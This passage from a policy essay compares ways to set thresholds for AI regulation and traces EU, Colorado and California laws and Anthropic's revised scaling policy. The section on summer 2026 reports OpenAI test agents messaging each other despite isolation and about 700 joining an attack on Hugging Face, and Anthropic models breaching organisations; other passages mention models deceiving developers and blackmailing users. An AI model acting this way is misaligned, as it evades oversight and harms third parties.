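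Compute works better for deciding which models need a closer look. In the EU, a developer can argue that a model above the compute threshold doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one. These exceptions make the rule fit the danger better, but they bring back some of the discretion that a fixed threshold was supposed to remove.

### Revenue and research spending

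Revenue is even easier to check than compute. California counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, so a company can't get under the threshold by moving its sales to a subsidiary. A high revenue threshold is the best protection against entry-barrier capture, because it exempts a start-up with few customers whatever it builds.

A revenue threshold can miss a dangerous model, because the model may earn nothing. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024 before it had a product. A company like that could train a very powerful model and use it only internally, without owing the duties that California's SB 53 places on large developers. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

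A revenue threshold also invites corrosive capture, because each increase exempts more companies and their lobbyists can always say they are protecting start-ups. California raised its proposed threshold from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was in the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists the increase among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". A developer with $400 million in revenue is hardly a start-up, though it is much smaller than OpenAI.

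Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the threshold on spending instead. Their sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This would cover a well-funded company even if it had no customers. They expect this threshold to need fewer updates than one based on compute, since the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do.

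They would also attach the duties to the company instead of to each model. Some dangers come from how a company behaves. It might fail to protect a secret algorithm from foreign spies, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. Other dangers come from combining a developer's models. A model that acts skilfully on its own could be much more dangerous together with one that knows a lot about biological weapons.

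Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, but leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A company that changes its model every week could set a high threshold to avoid reporting. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies report on major new abilities in their systems at regular intervals, and also before any decision likely to increase those abilities substantially, whatever the company calls it.

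A company could try to evade a spending threshold by splitting its research among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in a field of five to ten American firms. Their answer is weaker to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies spending far less than $1 billion. In that case, they say, society would still need special rules for the largest developers, but they admit they have no very good plan for everyone else.

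Company-based regulation protects small developers from entry barriers, but because it covers so few companies, it may leave the regulator too close to the large ones. A regulator that deals with the same five to ten firms every week, and hires from them, is a likely candidate for cultural capture.

### Tested capability

A rule based on tested capability addresses the actual concern most directly. Testers might give one group of novices a model and another group only the internet, ask both to plan a step in making a pathogen, and compare the results. If the model helped a great deal, its developer would have to add safeguards or delay the release.

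The results of capability tests depend on how hard the testers try. A model that fails when it has one minute and no tools may succeed with a day and a web browser. A developer also can't be certain before training whether its model will reach a capability threshold, so this kind of threshold fits poorly with California's preference for early answers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly object that a capability threshold rewards companies for not knowing what their models can do. Suppose a test costs $1 million and a bad result would bring $50 million of new duties. A company that expects a bad result can save $51 million by not running the test. The obvious remedy is to require testing from every developer above a certain level of compute or spending, and base any further duties on the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan are open to duties triggered by clearly demonstrated dangers, but want legislators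 to use such triggers cautiously while experts still disagree about what would count as a demonstration.

Some proposed thresholds are hard to define. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for legislation that included a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models to develop their successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. This is a way to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. A few weeks earlier, Lorica (2026) had asked in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether recursive self-improvement would include a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Representative Greg Casar wants to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control",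 and a total ban like this would also need a way to identify which systems meet that description.

A very high capability threshold can also make a strong power nearly useless. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. In *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), Mother Jones objects that the government couldn't regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people.

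That goes too far, because the bill would still require testing, safety plans and incident reports, and ordinary criminal law would still apply. But the word "imminent" is a serious problem. A test can show that a model gives good advice on making a pathogen, but not that someone is about to use it. SB 53 uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define the risks that developers must assess, but it only requires a risk to be foreseeable and material, which is a much easier standard to meet before anyone gets hurt.

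A capability threshold guards against entry-barrier capture by exempting newcomers whose models aren't dangerous, and it covers a large company's dangerous model even if the model was cheap to train. But it is vulnerable to corrosive capture, because the companies know the most about the tests and can argue for ones their models will pass. It can also become an entry barrier if companies need a licence to exceed it, as Altman proposed.

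### Use

A use-based rule applies to what a system does, whatever model it runs on. The EU's list of high-risk uses, for example, includes deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Such rules work well for many of the harms AI causes now. A hospital can compare a triage system's decisions with what happened to its patients, which the developer of the underlying model usually can't.

Defining where a use begins is surprisingly difficult. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, healthcare and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the bill covered small decisions leading up to the final one. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would decide who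 saw the advertisement. They concede that a judge might have rejected this reading as absurd, but a cautious employer would still have paid for legal advice.

Use-based rules guard against entry barriers in model development, because a new developer can train whatever it likes, but they can create barriers elsewhere. A national hospital chain can write impact assessments more cheaply per patient than a rural clinic, and a large software supplier can offer to write them for its customers. Use-based rules also leave room for corrosive capture by developers, who can support strict rules on use knowing that their customers will do most of the compliance work. Mistral, which sells models, campaigned for the EU to regulate products instead of models, a policy that would have suited its business.

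### One model, four organisations

An example shows how much depends on whether duties grow with capability, company size or use. Suppose a frontier developer trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations. An open-weight developer trains a smaller one with 4 × 10^25 and publishes it. A start-up adapts the open model, using very little compute, to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first, and a hospital buys the result. The last column of the table gives the cost to each of them of a $5 million duty that applied to everyone.

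| | Annual revenue | Over 10^25 (EU) | Over 10^26 (California) | Revenue over $500 million | Dangerous in tests | High-risk use | $5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | $20 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.025% |
| Open-weight developer | $200 million | Yes | No | No | Depends on the test | No | 2.5% |
| Start-up | $20 million | No | No | No | Depends on the test | Yes, unless small firms are exempt | 25% |
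| Hospital | $2 billion | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | 0.25% |

A threshold based on revenue alone would cover a high-revenue hospital that has never trained an AI model. This is why California applies its revenue test only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

Both compute thresholds probably exclude the start-up. California's definition of a frontier developer is based on the computing power a company has itself used, so the start-up seems exempt even if it adapts a model above the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A capability threshold is more likely to cover the start-up, because its product may inherit everything the open model can do, including abilities unrelated to patients.

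The details of the test matter most to the developer of an open-weight model. The model might pass a quick test but fail one that lets it reason for a day, and after publication anyone can give it that much time. If it fails, the developer may be unable to comply with the duties that follow. Ball notes that developers of open-weight models can't guarantee their safeguards, because others can remove them with very little compute. In 2025, he thought the benefits of such models probably still outweighed the extra risk, but that this could change.

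Now suppose that the $5 million duty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The open-weight developer, the start-up and any developer just below the threshold would pay nothing, while a developer just above it would pay 1 percent of its revenue. In California, a company below the threshold that has trained a frontier model must still publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but this costs far less. This jump in cost at the threshold might tempt a company to delay some sales until January, but it would hardly protect OpenAI from a serious rival. At the $100 million threshold in California's earlier draft, the same duty would have cost up to 5 percent of revenue.

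Legislators can impose heavier duties on larger companies without making the jump in cost at the threshold any larger. A duty that costs $50 million and starts at $5 billion of revenue, where the FRONTIER Act's top tier begins, also costs 1 percent of revenue at that threshold. Companies can't credibly call this duty an unfair burden on start-ups, because start-ups earn far less than $5 billion.

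None of these thresholds covers every harm in the example. A use-based rule applies to the hospital and the start-up, which are best placed to notice if the system sends patients with heart attacks home. But if a stranger downloads the open model and uses it to design a pathogen, the rule applies only to the stranger, who was already breaking the law. The EU's compute threshold or a capability threshold could have required the open-weight developer to test for this risk before publishing the model. California's threshold would not have, because the model was too small.

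### Should the law regulate development or use?

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues that the law should mostly leave development alone. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, writes for the firm that governments have long punished people for misusing technologies without regulating how engineers build them. Attacking someone with a hammer is a crime, but no special law governs making hammers. Fraud and discrimination are illegal whether or not they involve AI, so he would fund training for prosecutors. He argues that rules on development would give large companies another advantage over start-ups, which can't spare dozens of lawyers and engineers for compliance.

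a16z's later proposal, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, does accept one rule on development. Developers of base models would have to disclose who built the model, when they released it, what it is for, which languages it supports and its licence terms, with an exemption for less powerful models. SB 53 requires a very similar short report from frontier developers with revenue below $500 million. a16z therefore disagrees with California mainly about the additional duties of large developers, such as publishing their assessments of catastrophic risk, and start-ups don't have those duties.

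*The Precautionary Empire*, by a16z, says that safety groups often help to entrench incumbents and that some of their funders benefit from stifling competition. The groups' reaction to an exemption for start-ups would help to test this, as it would for companies.

Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 partly overlap with Perault's argument. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, when smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. He feared this would give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

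Newsom was right that size is a poor measure of danger, but a bill that misses some dangerous models can still be worth having for the ones it catches. Extending the bill to small models would also have made it harder on small companies. His complaint about basic functions is weaker. The same model can plan a holiday and help with a cyberattack, so its developer can't limit testing to harmless uses. The blogger TheZvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly amounted to having, disclosing and following a safety policy.

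A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and adds a test of company size. Its coverage also does not depend on where people deploy a model, so his stated objections to SB 1047 apply almost equally to SB 53. But SB 53 imposes much lighter duties, which suggests that he cared more about how demanding the duties were than about how the bill selected models.

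The best reply to Perault is that the law can't stop some harms at the point of use. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that learns during training to deceive people. A hospital that deploys it has little chance of detecting the deception and may be one of the victims. Rules requiring users to behave responsibly also wouldn't stop an AI system from blackmailing them. Other harms, such as theft of the model, can occur at the developer before it has any customers.

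Punishment after the fact also works badly when the damage is very large. A company that discriminates in hiring can pay compensation, and the prospect of paying encourages it to be careful. Someone who starts an epidemic can't compensate the dead and may not care about prison. The law regulates how people make explosives but leaves hammers alone because one person with a hammer can do only so much damage.

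How much this matters depends on whether AI makes such attacks more likely. A16z's roadmap says that AI adds no new cyber risk on balance, "since AI enhances the capabilities of both attackers and defenders". But AI may not help both sides equally or at the same time. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a hospital has to repair all of its old software, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than releasing a pathogen. If a16z is right about the balance, the case for regulating development is much weaker, though deceptive models would still be a reason for some regulation.

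The law can combine these approaches, and even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who prefer to regulate companies, accept some rules on use. A sensible way to divide the duties is to give each one to whoever can prevent the harm. Ball lists several jobs for which only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security problems and making a model resistant to manipulation. But when a hospital uses an AI system, only the hospital can make sure a doctor reviews the system's decisions about its patients. If a developer asks for a rule that would make the hospital answer for flaws in the model's training, legislators should suspect the developer is trying to pass on its own costs.

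## Are rules for future systems easier to pass than rules for present ones?

When a law sets a capability threshold above every existing model, no company has to withdraw a product or hire a compliance officer right away, so few have much reason to fight it. If politics works this way, people who want AI regulation should seek rules for systems that don't exist yet and wait for new models to reach the threshold.

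The reasoning is close to Stigler's. Suppose a duty would cost a company $50 million, but only if it builds a model above the threshold. Its managers think there is an even chance it will do so in four years, and they discount future costs at 15 percent a year. Avoiding the duty is then worth only about $14 million to them today.

(0.5 × $50 million) / 1.15^4 ≈ $14.3 million

A rule about future systems can also attract people who disagree about the danger. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop this approach in 2023, makes this argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who think dangerous models are imminent can support such a rule because they will expect it to bring important safeguards soon. Those who think such models are decades away, or impossible, can support it too, because they will expect it to require little more than some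 testing.

The same features may make the rule weak. A company can endorse a distant duty because doing so makes it look responsible, so its endorsement is poor evidence of its motives. No victim can testify at the hearings, or complain if the legislature later repeals the law. The discount also shrinks as the threshold gets closer. Once the company in the example is about to finish its model, it has the full $50 million at stake, and it may also have customers waiting. If the argument is right, these rules will pass easily and come under attack when they start to apply.

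### The European postponement

The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Its duties for high-risk uses deal with harms that already happen, such as hiring software that rejects qualified people, while its duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk are mostly about catastrophes that haven't happened. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties and let the systemic-risk duties go ahead.

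The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The EU published the law on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models.

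In July 2025, Mistral, Airbus and others asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models. They didn't get the pause for general-purpose models, but that request was harder to grant. Those rules were due to begin within weeks, which left no time to amend the Act, while the main high-risk duties were still a year away.

The delay also had practical reasons. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the law as aiming to reduce the regulatory burden and address acknowledged implementation problems. One such problem was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to show compliance. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and support tools, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems, according to FoxxeLabs'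 *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. The final law dropped that link and uses the latest date, so the duties won't begin sooner even if the standards are ready early.

Judged by the public interest, the delay still leaves people applying for jobs or loans for another 16 months without protections that the EU had promised. It is hard to tell whether companies caused the delay or only benefited from it, since officials had a plausible reason of their own for it.

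The Omnibus also contains a counterexample to this argument. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from December 2026. These harms already occur, but the victims are easy to sympathise with and hardly any respectable company would defend the product.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination caused by the use of an AI system. They also had to complete annual impact assessments, run risk management programmes and notify the attorney general if they found discrimination, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

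The Act never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and then spent two years urging legislators to revise it. In 2025 they failed to agree on changes but postponed the start date to 30 June 2026. Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It covers only automated technology used to make "consequential decisions" about people, and it removes the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Companies must still disclose their use of such technology and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation from January 2027.

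California's SB 53, which is mainly about catastrophic risks from frontier models, became law in September 2025 and took effect on schedule in January 2026. California kept its law on a mostly future harm, while the other state retreated from regulating a present one.

What survived of Colorado's law resembles California's SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish their plans and report incidents, so the two laws differ less than this suggests. The bans on releasing unreasonably risky models in California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act did not survive. In all three states, duties to disclose lasted better than duties to prevent harm, whether the harm was discrimination or a catastrophe.

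Colorado and the EU may not be independent cases either. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to growing concern about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's efforts to override state laws and the EU's agreement in May 2026 to delay its own duties. It reports that this concern led Colorado to set up the bipartisan committee that recommended the changes. The EU agreed to the delay too late to have prompted the committee, but the Commission had proposed it in November 2025, and opponents of the Colorado law could cite that proposal.

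### Other explanations

The table adds SB 1047 and the European ban on abusive images to the two pairs, because both break the pattern.

| Rule | Main danger | Who bears the cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Present | Businesses and public bodies in many sectors | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Mostly future | A few developers | Fines possible since August 2026 |
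| EU ban on AI for abusive images | Present | Few legitimate businesses | Passed in 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Present | Developers and deployers in many sectors | Replaced before it took effect |
| California's SB 1047 | Mostly future | A few developers | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly future | A few developers | In force since January 2026 |

The number of businesses that must pay to comply fits these outcomes better than whether the danger is present or future. A rule on hiring or lending software affects banks, hospitals, schools and employers, and every legislator's district has some of these. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies are at the frontier of AI development.

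Employers and banks can oppose an AI bill with little extra effort because they already have trade associations, which they set up for other reasons. This helps offset the advantage that Olson's theory seems to predict for small groups, where five rich companies with a great deal at stake should organise more easily than fifty thousand employers. The frontier developers did organise against SB 1047, but they had less reason to fight SB 53 because it required little that they weren't already doing.

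Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, similarly writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that, in the current political environment, it is much easier to require practices that developers already follow than ones nobody follows yet. He says the policymakers he has dealt with care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down. If he is right, the laws that seem to be about future systems may have passed partly because they required practices developers already followed.

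SB 1047 supports his view. The disasters it was meant to prevent were mostly hypothetical, but the bill would have required developers to write safety plans and build shutdown controls almost at once, and they fought it hard. The audits in an early draft of SB 53 count even more against the original argument, because legislators removed them within two months even though they would not have begun until 2030.

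A better version of the argument is that a rule passes more easily if it won't soon cost many organised companies much money. Legislators can achieve this by aiming the rule at future systems, covering very few companies, or asking very little of them. If they do all three, the law may have almost no effect.

### Grandfathering, late starts and if-then commitments

Grandfathering is one of several ways legislators can put off a rule's cost. The AI Act, for example, gives developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. If the cutoff for that exemption moves to the new date of December 2027, employers can avoid the duties for years by buying hiring software before then.

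An exemption for existing products protects incumbents, which is why Yandle treated it as a warning sign. Such an exemption matters less for frontier models than for power stations, because developers replace their models so often. A permanent exemption for existing companies would be much worse, since OpenAI could release new models for decades without following the rules a newcomer would have to follow.

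A delayed start gives everyone time to prepare, but it also gives opponents time to organise. Both the European high-risk duties and Colorado's Act passed with a delay of about two years, so they were also rules for the future when they passed. Opponents got them changed as the deadline approached. The original argument would lead us to expect this for rules about future systems, but it happened even though these laws were about present ones.

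If-then commitments take effect when a model has a certain dangerous capability, rather than on a set date. A company promises, or a law requires, that certain safeguards will be in place by then, and that the developer will delay the model if they aren't. Karnofsky's main example in the Carnegie Endowment paper is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release the model only if even determined users could not get such advice from it. It would also have to store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't do this should not release the model, or even keep it. Because tests are imprecise, the duties can begin when the results suggest that the capability is near.

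In principle, a capability trigger is better than a start date, because developers of harmless models never face the duties and a sudden advance brings them into force sooner. But people must still accept the trigger when a model reaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a promise people might have made in 2020 to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and development continued.

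One explanation is that people move the line whenever a model reaches it. Another is that the 2020 lines would have been in the wrong place, because a model can deceive someone in a test without being able to do much damage. Anthropic changed one of its own triggers for a similar reason in October 2024, when it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, at the level it had first chosen, didn't require stricter safeguards. Such decisions may be sensible, but the company making them would also have to pay for the safeguards.

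### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known if-then commitment. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026.

The safeguards for more capable models had become a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

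In its announcement, Anthropic gave two further reasons. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. The other reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate", which had made it unlikely that governments would require the same safeguards of everyone.

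Karnofsky led the revision and wants readers to see it mainly as correcting a design mistake. He is hardly neutral, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But some of what he reports is unflattering to the company. Its leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against theft by governments, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models had not reached the thresholds, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

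The timing fits the prediction that resistance returns near the threshold. On 10 February 2026, according to Anthropic's log of changes, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own aims. Two weeks later, the company's new policy removed the threshold. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work.

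The pledge had also been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote had always let the company relax its safeguards. At first it could do so only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version it was enough that a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't have kept.

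But some people had relied on the promise. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another objected that people who can change a commitment whenever they like haven't committed to anything. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal, and that its purpose had been to lead to regulation rather than a voluntary pause.

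Parts of the commitment did last. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the safeguards it had promised for models that might help to make biological weapons, and it has kept them. That same month, though, it narrowed the security standard to exclude some threats from insiders. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have made its models so resistant to misuse without the policy. The new version also promises to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic can't yet argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only if it has a clear lead over its competitors.

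This policy was voluntary. If a law required every competitor to pause too, Anthropic would not fall behind by pausing, but the test results would be no clearer. The pressure that Karnofsky describes would be just as strong if the law told the company to judge its own models, so an if-then law needs someone else to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

SB 53 requires developers to keep the promises in their published safety frameworks. This didn't stop Anthropic from changing its policy, because it meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Any company can do the same and put its most ambitious promises in a document the state can't enforce.

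### Does talk of catastrophe help the industry?

Critics say that this attention to future systems suits the companies. An essay in Undark suggests that the people who build and profit from AI may be leading the calls to worry about human extinction because warning about a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harms their products cause now. If the warnings also use up legislators' time and sympathy, the industry achieves corrosive capture while appearing to ask for regulation.

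Part of this claim is testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about immediate harms such as bias or misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then asked how worried participants were about various risks.

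The headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more overall. This is good evidence against the idea that more concern about one danger leaves less for another. It is weaker evidence about politics, because reading a few headlines is very different from following the news for years, and a legislature can deal with fewer issues than a person can worry about. A committee that spends its only free afternoon on bioweapons can't also hold a hearing on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open how governments set agendas and divide funding and expertise.

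Public opinion doesn't explain which rules survived. If legislators followed the concerns that Hoes and Gilardi measured, rules on discrimination should have been more likely to survive than rules on catastrophes, and in Colorado and the EU they weren't. General polls on regulation don't help much. In the survey Hendrix cites, most Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but someone could give that answer because they worried about lost jobs, runaway superintelligence or chatbots that harm children. The Pew survey on AI's risks has the same problem. Neither survey shows that voters prefer rules for future systems to rules for present ones, or that they would notice if a legislature swapped one for the other.

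*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics would have to prove each step of their claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. If they say it does so by feeding hype and investment, they would have to show that it caused the investment, when the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and then that the investment drew attention away from present harms. *Nature* made a version of the critics' argument in a 2023 editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies by asking why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

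The history of these laws mostly supports the reply. Opponents of Colorado's discrimination law said that its duties would stifle innovation, a usual company objection to regulation, and had no need to mention extinction. The White House opposed both that law and Utah's bill on frontier models. California has passed laws on training data and watermarks as well as SB 53. The critics' best example is the EU's Code of Practice, where the two concerns did compete for space in one document. The Code dropped large-scale discrimination from its compulsory list of risks and kept the risks closer to catastrophes.

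A critic who thinks a company is supporting rules for future systems to avoid rules for present ones could test this by looking at how the company acts on both. Suspicion is warranted if the company endorses a frontier law while its trade association campaigns against a law on hiring software. A company that supports both laws, or opposes both, doesn't fit the theory.

### After the summer of 2026

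Until July 2026, opponents of frontier laws could say that the danger of AI systems escaping their developers' control was hypothetical. That month, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

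The incidents changed how companies behaved. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A few months earlier, Karnofsky had written that he didn't believe any frontier company would pause on its own for a significant time because of a policy like Anthropic's. He may still be right, since two weeks is short and OpenAI was reacting to an actual attack. But the pause suggests that an embarrassing incident can make a company act faster than a threshold it chose years before.

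The effect on legislation is less clear. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, the same week that the company called for mandatory national rules. By the end of that month, though, Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI, and the companies had signed an accord that no court can enforce. Congress had still passed no frontier law by early December. Trahan's stricter bill and Amodei's outline for legislation both appeared in November, but Democrats also won both houses that month, which may matter more than the attack.

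The incidents can't explain the main laws either, because California and New York had already passed theirs and the EU had agreed in May to postpone its high-risk duties. The incidents are more useful for testing whether legislators can correctly describe a future danger when they write rules for it. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it would have had to qualify under another clause, such as the one on models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Trahan's revised bill would widen the range of incidents that companies must report. Because that change would apply to their existing systems, their reaction to it will be better evidence of what they want than their support for rules about future systems.

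## Who writes the technical standards and checks compliance?

A legislature can pass a sound AI law but leave others to define its most important terms. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and someone has to decide what that means for software that screens job applicants. A strict standard might limit the gap between the software's error rates for men and women, while a weak one might only require the supplier to record them. Both would fit the Act's wording, so the industry could weaken the law by securing a weak standard.

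The people who write technical standards, or check that companies follow them, usually need something from the industry. Standards committees need engineers whose employers will pay for their time. Auditors need clients, and evaluators need access to unreleased models. Auditors and evaluators may also hope to work for one of the companies later.

### The European standards committee

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to write technical standards for the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it complies with the duties it covers. An authority can still overcome that presumption by showing that a product breaks the law. Companies may prove compliance another way, but few will want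 the extra work.

A joint committee of the two organisations, called JTC 21, drafts the standards. National standards bodies, such as France's AFNOR, send experts to it and vote on the drafts. The experts' employers usually pay for their time, so Microsoft can send engineers to meetings for years, while a charity for disabled workers may struggle to send one person.

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. It sorted members by employer, so the figure doesn't show whose views prevailed. A small German maker of medical software may want different standards than Google does, and a consultant may work for either. The drafts and members' proposals would reveal more, but the committee keeps most of them private.

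The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025, and the lack of standards later became a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Some of the companies that gained from the postponement may have had staff on the committee. Nobody has shown that they slowed the work on purpose, and writing standards for a new technology is hard. Legislators could still remove any incentive to delay by having the duties begin on time whether or not the standards are ready.

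The Commission can reject a poor standard, or write its own specifications if the committee's are inadequate, but it needs experts to judge the committee's work. The supplier of a hiring or credit system generally checks its own compliance. The Act requires an outside assessor for only a few kinds of high-risk system.

### Private regulators

How much discrimination to accept in exchange for efficiency is a political choice that engineers have no special authority to make. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call the industry's control over such choices a democratic deficit. They also think governments are too slow to turn their goals into technical rules. They propose that governments set the required outcome, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed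 regulator, and the regulators would compete to find better methods. A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that automatically samples their transactions.

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market. But he and Gillian Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

If companies can choose their regulator, they may pick the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government audit the regulators against the outcomes it has set. That could work for fraudulent bank transactions, which are common enough to count, but it would work badly for catastrophes that have never happened, because careful and careless regulators would both have perfect records.

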